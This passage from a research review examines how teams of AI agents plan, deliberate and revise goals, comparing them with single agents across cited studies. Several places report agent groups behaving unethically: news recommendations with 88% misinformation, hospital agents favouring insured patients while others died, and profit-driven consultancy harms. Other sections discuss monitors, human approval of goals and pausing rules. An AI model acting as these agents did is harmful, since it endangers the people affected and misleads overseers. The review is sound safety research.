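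In one of the software tasks, agents must get a news site as many views as possible from 50 recommended articles, with no more than 5% misinformation. In one run, one agent promised in a document to minimise misinformation, while another wrote code that ranked the articles with the highest misinformation scores first. The resulting recommendations contained 88% misinformation, compared with 20% for a single agent. Since neither agent had seen the other's work, this looks more like an uncaught programming error than a change of values. Even so, the group produced a result that no member would have endorsed.

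The gap also depends on the model. The researchers repeated the experiment with a later model, Claude Opus 4.5, and put all scores on a scale from 0 to 1.

| Task | Ethics gap with Opus 4.1 | Ethics gap with Opus 4.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Consultancy | 0.483 | 0.045 |
| Deciding which patients to treat for sepsis | 0.154 | 0.007 |
| News recommendations | 0.142 | 0.142 |

Opus 4.5 almost closed the gap in the first two settings. In the third, single agents and organisations both behaved better than before, but the gap between them stayed the same. Claude Sonnet 4 had large gaps, as Opus 4.1 did, while GPT-4.1 and GPT-5-mini had no consistent gap. GPT-4.1 scored poorly on ethics both alone and in an organisation. GPT-5-mini's organisations were often less effective than its single agents, partly because their agents sent emails in the wrong format. These models all date from 2025, and newer ones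 may behave differently.

### Are groups unwise by nature?

None of these studies shows that groups are naturally less wise than individuals. That would require evidence that, under almost any rules, a group does worse than a single agent with the same model, task and budget.

Shen and colleagues come closest to a fair comparison. They kept the model and the task the same, gave the single consultant a list of the organisation's roles, and asked it to simulate a discussion among them. But they don't report giving the consultant and the organisation the same number of tokens. This could matter a great deal, because more effort on profit leads to worse behaviour in these tasks. A single agent might make its loan plan both more profitable and less ethical just by working on it for longer. A fairer test would let one agent revise its proposal until it had used as many tokens as the whole organisation.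 On HiddenBench, He and colleagues made this kind of comparison for accuracy, and the same method would work for ethics.

Single agents can be unwise too. GovSim's models usually chose unsustainable harvests when they answered alone, and discussion made the stronger ones better at conserving the resource. A single model's moral judgements can also conflict with each other. *Incoherent by Design?* (2026) gives an example about library funding, in which a model praises equal access for every community but also accepts that putting the money into the busiest branches could be morally justifiable. It would be hard to get a consistent policy from that model, whether it worked alone or in a group.

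The narrower claim that splitting decisions among several agents creates new ways to fail is more convincing. One agent that controlled all five boats would have no reason to take more than 50 fish, since it would bear the whole loss the next month. An agent that writes an entire loan proposal can't assume another agent is handling the ethics. These problems come from how the group divides its rewards, information and responsibilities, and a larger or cleverer group can still have them.

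The choice of tasks may also make groups look worse than they are. Shen and colleagues chose tasks in which profit and ethics conflict, and in the consultancy tasks a single agent could usually see the problem by reading the request. A group might do better when the harm is hard to see. Suppose only a specialist who had read thousands of pages of medical records could tell that a profitable treatment was dangerous. A single agent with too much to read might miss the danger, while a group could catch it if the others listened to the specialist.

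## Which design choices make foresight and sound goal revision more likely?

A team of agents can ignore a specialist who has seen a danger. Whether it does depends on several design choices: who can message whom, what the team writes down, how alike its members are, what happens to an objection and who may change the goal. Researchers have compared some of the options carefully, but most of their experiments measure how often a team completes a task, so they are better evidence about competence than about foresight or goal revision.

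Many experiments also give the team a bigger budget than the single agent it competes with. Fan, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of Collective AI*, would credit a design choice only if the *collaboration gain*,

Γ = team's performance / performance of a single agent with the same budget,

is reliably above 1. Suppose a team solves 60% of some problems and a single agent solves 50%, but the agent would solve 62% if it could spend as much as the team. The gain looks like 1.2 and is really 0.97.

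### Team structure

*Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) compared a single agent with four kinds of team on six kinds of task. In an *independent* team, the members work alone and a final step combines their answers. Members of a *flat* team talk to each other, while members of a *centralised* team work through an orchestrator. A *mixed* team has an orchestrator and also lets members talk to each other. The study used the same prompts and tools throughout and nine models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, for a total of 260 combinations of model, structure and task. The table shows each team's success rate relative to the single agent's on four of the tasks.

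| Task | Single agent | Independent | Flat | Centralised | Mixed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Financial analysis | 34.9% | +57% | +74.5% | +80.8% | +73.1% |
| Workplace tasks | 62.9% | −11% | +5.6% | −1.2% | −1.2% |
| Fixing software | 52.2% | −14.9% | −5.4% | −3.1% | −2.1% |
| Crafting in Minecraft | 56.8% | −70.0% | −41.5% | −50.3% | −39.1% |

On web research, flat teams did 9.2% better than a single agent, while independent teams did 35% worse. On tasks in a computer terminal, centralised teams did 19.2% worse than a single agent. Overall, teams averaged 0.3% worse.

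Financial analysis is easy to divide among agents. One reads the news, another reads company filings, a third looks at operations, and the orchestrator combines their findings. Crafting can't be split up this way. To make a stone wall, a single agent looks up the recipe, moves the stone to the crafting grid and crafts the wall. A centralised team assigned one agent to the recipe and another to the inventory, although every agent could already see the inventory, and only the third agent's work was necessary.

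The crafting result is a reason for caution about using a team to plan, because each crafting step depends on the one before, as the steps of a long plan often do. But it is weak evidence about foresight, because the plans are only a few steps long and the task doesn't test whether agents can spot a move that looks good now but causes trouble much later.

Kim and colleagues also report that teams stop helping once a single agent succeeds more than about 45% of the time. The rule fitted 15 of 16 pairings of model and task on the software and terminal tasks. But results on the same benchmark resemble each other, and when the researchers allowed for this, the term for the rule in their statistical model was no longer significant. The clearest remaining finding was that teams do better on tasks where single agents do better, which is a different and less surprising claim.

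It is also unclear whether the teams and the single agent had equal budgets. The researchers say they matched the total number of reasoning tokens, but the teams took between 1.6 and 6.2 times as many turns as the single agent, and one passage describes these figures as multiples of the token budget. If the teams did have more tokens, the results are less favorable to them than they appear, both where they lost and where they won.

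### How errors spread

The study estimates how much extra work coordination failures cause, based on the text the agents produce. This measure, called *error amplification*, is 17.2 for independent teams, 7.8 for flat teams, 5.1 for mixed teams and 4.4 for centralised ones, compared with 1 for a single agent. The 17.2 does not mean that independent teams make 17 times as many mistakes. Averaged over all the tasks, they failed 63.0% of the time and single agents 53.4%, so the teams failed about 1.2 times as often. Flat and centralised teams failed about as often as single agents.

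Designers can learn more from the types of error. Centralised teams left out necessary context at a rate of 8.3%, compared with 11.2% for flat teams and 24.1% for independent ones, and they also contradicted themselves least. An orchestrator that reads everything before passing it on seems to catch these mistakes. But in mixed teams, the rate of failures such as misread messages and clashing assignments reached 12.4%, compared with 1.8% in centralised teams. Their members take direction from both an orchestrator and each other, so they can easily receive conflicting instructions.

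An orchestrator does not always help. Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Test-Time Compute Scales Better with Parallel Agent Teams*, found that teams of ten agents did worse when an orchestrator assigned the work than when the agents shared a forum. The orchestrator probably had little to add because all the agents were trying to improve the same kind of solution and an automatic scorer gave them feedback on how well they were doing. In financial analysis, by contrast, somebody had to combine the separate pieces of work.

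Cemri, Pan and colleagues (2025), in *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?*, looked at failure more closely. They classified what went wrong in 1,642 records from seven systems and found 14 kinds of failure in three groups:

- 44.2% came from the design of the system, such as agents that repeated steps or didn't know when to stop.
- 32.3% came from agents working at cross purposes, such as ignoring what another agent had told them.
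- 23.5% came from checking, such as finishing without verifying the result.

In one record, an agent managing a phone app could see that the username had to be a phone number. It didn't tell its supervisor, so the supervisor, which never asked, kept sending an email address. The agents could have avoided this error without being cleverer. Cemri and colleagues also changed a simulated software company in which one officer could end a discussion before the chief executive had agreed. Giving the chief executive the final say raised the success rate by 9.4%. The models were from around the GPT-4 and Claude 3 era, so failure rates will be different for today's teams.

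*Why Do Agent Teams Fail Across Boundaries?* (2026) provides a newer list of failures that is more relevant to goal revision. It covers teams whose members hold private information, and its categories include "detection without consequence" and "instruction over evidence". A group with either problem can have good evidence against its goal and still keep pursuing it.

### Teams against one agent with the same budget

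In *Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning*, Tran and Kiela (2026) gave a single agent and five kinds of team the same number of thinking tokens to answer questions that required combining several facts. With 500 tokens, the single agent averaged 39.0% and the best kind of team, which used debate, averaged 38.0%. Teams did better with only 100 tokens, but they discount this result because they consider 100 tokens too few for any useful reasoning.

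Their explanation uses a theorem from information theory. Let *Y* be the right answer, *C* everything the single agent can read and *M* the messages that agents write on the basis of *C*. Then

I(*Y*; *M*) ≤ I(*Y*; *C*),

where I is again the amount that one quantity reveals about another. A summary can't contain more information about the answer than the text it summarises, so an ideal reader should prefer the text. Real agents aren't ideal readers. If *C* is so long that an agent misses half of what matters, a team that divides up the reading may come out ahead, as Tran and Kiela acknowledge. Long projects such as Carlini's compiler are often like this.

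*PACE* (Sajjadi Mohammadabadi, 2026) audited nine studies, including Tran and Kiela's. In 123 comparisons, a team of agents beat one attempt by a single agent, but in 53 of these the team's advantage disappeared when the single agent could make several attempts. Teams were on average 4.2 percentage points less accurate than the stronger baselines.

In Sajjadi Mohammadabadi's own experiment, agents that debated with split evidence did worse than random guessing among the four options, even though splitting the evidence should favour a team, since no member can then answer alone. They also did worse than agents that received messages with mismatched content, and much worse than the fact-forwarding groups did on HiddenBench.

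If a designer pays for a team of agents, planning is a sensible thing to spend money on. In *Scaling Inference-Time Compute with Teams of Coding Agents* (2026), teams beat a solo agent but cost more, and teams whose agents had to wait for one another took about three and a half times as long. Planning gave the best return for its cost, though a plan for a coding task may not extend beyond the end of the task.

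### Shared memory

An agent's plan can continue after the agent stops running only if the agent leaves a record that others can use. The record has to include the reasons for each step, which agents in the AI Village tended to lose.

Wang and colleagues' flat teams, which had no assigned roles, give the best controlled evidence that sharing a record helps. Each of ten agents had its own workspace and 12 hours to improve a solution, and all ten could read and post to a shared forum. On eight of 12 tasks, the team did better than the best of ten agents that worked for the same time without a forum. On one machine-learning task, the average team scored 79.0 and the best of ten separate agents scored 69.1. Doubling a lone agent's time from six hours to 12 raised its average only from 52.0 to 52.7, while adding a teammate within the same total budget raised it by 5.4 points.

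Larger forums weren't better. On all four tasks where the researchers tried it, a team of 100 scored lower than a team of 64, and ten separate teams of ten beat one team of 100 by between 8% and 30%. Their explanation is mostly statistical. If scores follow a normal distribution with mean *μ* and standard deviation *σ*, the best of *N* independent attempts averages

*μ* + *σa*,

where *a* is about 1.54 for ten attempts and 2.51 for 100. On the machine-learning task, agents had a mean of 52.1 and a standard deviation of 11.8, and teams had 79.0 and 8.5.

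| 100 agents used as | Predicted best score |
|---|---|
| 100 separate agents | 52.1 + 2.51 × 11.8 ≈ 81.7 |
| Ten teams of ten | 79.0 + 1.54 × 8.5 ≈ 92.1 |

A single team of 100 agents gets only one attempt, so it has to rely on its average performance. For nine of the 12 tasks, the model correctly predicted whether teams or agents would win.

These agents all worked at the same time, so the experiment shows that a record can spread discoveries, but not that it can sustain a plan for months. Choosing the best of ten teams also requires a way to score them. A designer can score code by timing it, but there is no comparable test for ranking ten proposals about what a group should aim for.

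A shared record also preserves mistakes, such as the goal drift that some models inherited from a weaker one and the Hugging Face agents' false belief about the scorer. In *Beyond Individual Intelligence*, a survey of multi-agent systems, Qi, Ma and colleagues (2026) warn that a made-up fact or a misdirected message can spread through several rounds until nobody can find where it began.

Designers could make agents less likely to rely on false notes by recording who made each claim and whether they observed or inferred it. They could also keep the goal in a file that agents can read but not edit, so that gradual changes in the working notes don't change the goal. These precautions use more tokens and make agents slower to trust useful notes. To test whether recording sources helps, researchers could plant one false lesson in a team's memory and count how many later agents rely on it with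 and without its source attached.

### Different models and roles

Suppose three agents vote and each is wrong 20% of the time. If their mistakes are independent, the majority is wrong 10.4% of the time. But suppose half of each agent's mistakes come from a shared blind spot, which makes all three wrong at once on 10% of questions. The majority is then wrong 13.1% of the time, and adding more copies can't bring this below 10%. A member without the blind spot could disagree with the others on those questions, although they would still outvote it.

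Using different models is the obvious way to find such a member, and in *The Wisdom of Artificial Deliberative Crowds*, mixed groups did make smaller errors after deliberating. Kim and colleagues got less encouraging results when they tried 13 mixtures on the web research task. Mixed centralised teams did 12.6 percentage points worse on average than teams of only the stronger model. Mixed flat teams did 2 points better, which the researchers attribute mostly to the stronger member. In one odd exception using Anthropic's models, a weak orchestrator directing strong subagents scored 42%, while an all-strong team scored 32%.

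This doesn't settle whether diversity reduces shared mistakes, because many mixtures combined a strong model with a weak one. A better experiment would use models that are equally accurate but wrong about different questions, and would measure how often the whole group makes the same error.

Giving copies of one model different roles takes fewer resources but probably does less. In *At Equal Inference Cost, Multi-Agent Structure Does Not Beat a Single Frozen Agent*, Dylan, Brennan and colleagues (2026) built a team from a planner, an agent that acts and a critic, all running on the same 7-billion-parameter model. They ran an automated search for better instructions for each role, with a limit on total model calls, and did the same for a single agent. On household tasks in a text-based simulation, the team succeeded 76.9% of the time and the single agent 75.4%, a difference well within what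 chance could produce, although the team used 1.8 times as many calls during the test. The search left the planner and the critic with no special instructions.

Assigning roles to agents might help more with a stronger model, since a small one has little expertise to divide among them. But a job title doesn't give an agent new knowledge, and a "sceptic" that is a copy of the same model has the same blind spots as the agent it criticises.

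### Protecting disagreement

When a group has a bad goal, the first member to notice is in the minority, so how the group treats minority views matters even more for revising goals than for getting answers right.

In *Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems*, Pitre, Hou and colleagues (2026) examined 3,211 failed discussions on subjects from medicine to ethics. The groups failed more often because they settled too early or couldn't recover from an error than because of isolated mistakes in the first round. Many failures appeared just after the agents first saw each other's answers. Because the researchers selected failures, their counts don't show how often discussion does harm. In one forecasting case from *Coordination as an Architectural Layer for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems*, mutual criticism eliminated a correct minority view.

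A simple model in Sajjadi Mohammadabadi's paper shows when this matters most. In each round of discussion, a wrong agent becomes right with probability *g*, and a right agent becomes wrong with probability *h*. Discussion then lowers accuracy whenever the share of agents that are right is above

*g* / (*g* + *h*).

If *g* is 0.3 and *h* is 0.1, the threshold is 75%. A group that starts at 60% rises to 66% after one round, and a group that starts at 90% falls to 84%. If protecting dissenters halved *h* to 0.05, the threshold would rise to about 86% and the second group would fall only to 88.5%. In this model, a lone dissenter is as likely to give in as a member of a large majority, which is an important limitation.

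One safeguard is to have each agent write down its judgement before it reads anyone else's, and to keep those judgements on file. The evidence is mostly indirect. Choi and colleagues' agents did better by voting on their first answers than by debating them, and the failures that Pitre and colleagues reported often began when agents shared their private views. This safeguard takes a little extra time and duplicates some work.

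Adding a critic is the other common remedy, but it isn't enough. Dylan and colleagues' critic spoke up 163 times during the household tasks and never changed what the acting agent did. A verifier with too much power, however, can keep rejecting good answers, as happened in the search team discussed earlier. It would be more sensible to give a dissenter the right to a reply. The group could overrule the objection, but it would have to record why, and a later agent or a person could reopen the question if the reason turned out to be bad. A stubborn and mistaken agent could still waste everybody's time, so the group would need to limit how often agents can raise the same objection.

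### Who may change the goal?

The agents in the earlier example manage a reservoir for farmers and a town. If one of them discovers that their water releases are killing fish downstream, and their instructions don't mention fish, the group's response depends on its rule for changing goals.

Agents with a *fixed goal* keep pursuing it, which protects them against drift and persuasion. Software can help enforce the goal. *Maat* (2026) describes automatic checks that compare agents' outputs with a stated requirement and stop unhealthy runs. Such checks detect departures from the goal but not faults in it. The hospital agents that kept putting insured patients first, even as others died, would have passed a check that tested only whether they followed their goal.

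If the agents can *amend the goal by vote*, the agent that found the fish has to persuade a majority. A good argument could succeed, but in Rehm's fishery, votes on the same law depended heavily on how the ballot described it. A majority is also a weaker safeguard than it appears when the agents are copies of one model, because a message that misleads one copy will often mislead most of them.

An *orchestrator* that can change the goal alone is faster. In the harshest version of the fishery, groups in which one agent could pass laws avoided starvation more often than groups that voted. However, those laws dealt with fishing and exile, and the agents' instructions stayed the same throughout. An orchestrator that misreads the evidence or is manipulated misleads the whole group.

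The last rule lets agents propose a new goal but requires human approval before they adopt it. Here the farmers and the town would decide about their own river. However, the approver sees mainly what the group reports, and may approve proposals without careful review if they arrive too often. *The Ineliminable Anchor* (2026) adds that checking each component can't replace checking the whole system, and that feedback about consequences must reach someone able to act on it. For example, a person who approved each agent's task separately might never learn about the fish.

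Under any of these rules, a group that can drop a bad goal can also drop a good one. Suppose 1,000 groups each have a goal, and 50 of those goals are bad. On review, the groups recognise 80% of the bad goals but also mistake 10% of the good ones for bad.

| | Bad goals dropped | Good goals dropped |
|---|---|---|
| Groups decide alone | 40 | 95 |
| A person approves 90% of sound proposals and 20% of unsound ones | 36 | 19 |

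Without approval, most of the goals that groups abandon are good ones, because most goals were good to begin with. Requiring approval means that most abandoned goals are bad, but four more bad goals survive and somebody has to read 135 proposals. If a bad goal could be catastrophic, losing 95 good ones might be acceptable, so the right rule depends on the stakes as well as the error rates.

Frequent review makes a group more likely to abandon a good goal by mistake. If the chance of this is 2% each week, the group has only about a 36% chance of still having the goal after 50 weeks. It will probably fail to carry out a plan that takes that long, even if its foresight is good.

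A reasonable compromise is to make stopping easier than changing direction. Any agent could pause the work by giving a reason, the group could replace subgoals by itself, and a new final goal would need human approval. The reservoir team could then return to its last safe schedule while people considered the fish. In the Hugging Face incident, this arrangement would have given agents with impossible tasks a legitimate way to stop, though they might not have used it. Pausing can also do harm, particularly when a reservoir is in flood, and an agent could use it to obstruct the others.

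### Foresight in institutions or in members?

In *Distributional AGI Safety*, Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues (2025) would put many of the safeguards around the agents instead of inside them. They take seriously the possibility that human-level general intelligence will first appear in a group of less capable agents with complementary skills. Safeguards for individual systems could miss this, because no single member would be generally intelligent. They propose "sandbox economies", partly or completely closed off from the outside world, in which agents deal with each other through markets. They would use audits, human oversight and a reputation system to limit risks from the group as a whole.

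The lake from the previous section shows how an institution can supply foresight that its members lack. Suppose the agents have to buy permits, which cover only 50 fish a month in total. The fish survive even if no agent can predict next month's stock, and an agent that wants more fish has to buy permits from one that wants fewer. A record of past catches would also discourage cheating, since an agent that cheated would find fewer partners later.

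Institutional rules, such as a cap on permits, also stay the same when the agents change. *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (2025) points out that a new version of a model can fundamentally change how a group behaves, and recommends retesting any updated agent. Outsiders can also read such rules more easily than they can work out the goals of a thousand agents.

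But somebody has to choose the number 50 and notice when disease among the fish makes it too high. An institution responds only to what it measures or what its members report, so Tomašev and colleagues' proposal would still need agents or people who can foresee unfamiliar problems and are willing to report them. Better members can also help without any new institution. Switching to Claude Opus 4.5 nearly eliminated the AI organisations' ethics gap in two of three settings.

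On this evidence, a group should rely on both its institutions and its members. Institutions are better suited to harms that everyone can foresee but nobody has a reason to prevent, such as overfishing, while members are better at noticing what the rules left out. To revise its goals well, a group probably needs a reliable way for a member's warning to change a rule.

The ratings in the table reflect how directly the evidence bears on the capacity in the middle column, so some well-run experiments have low ratings.

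| Design choice | Capacity it could improve | Strength of the evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Orchestrator, for work that divides into parts | Long-term planning | Moderate for task success, weak for foresight |
| One agent, for steps that depend on each other | Long-term planning | Moderate, but from short tasks |
| Shared memory in small teams | Keeping and improving plans | Good for sharing discoveries, weak for plans that outlast an agent |
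| Equally capable but different models | Noticing shared mistakes | Weak and mixed |
| Different roles for one model | Deliberation | Weak, and mostly negative |
| Private first judgements and protected dissent | Deliberation and goal revision | Indirect |
| Fixed goal | Resistance to drift | Indirect, and no help if the goal is bad |
| Goal changes by vote or orchestrator | Goal revision | Weak, from experiments on laws |
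| Human approval of new final goals | Sound goal revision | Mostly argument |
| Markets, audits and reputation | Foresight about shared harms | Mostly argument |
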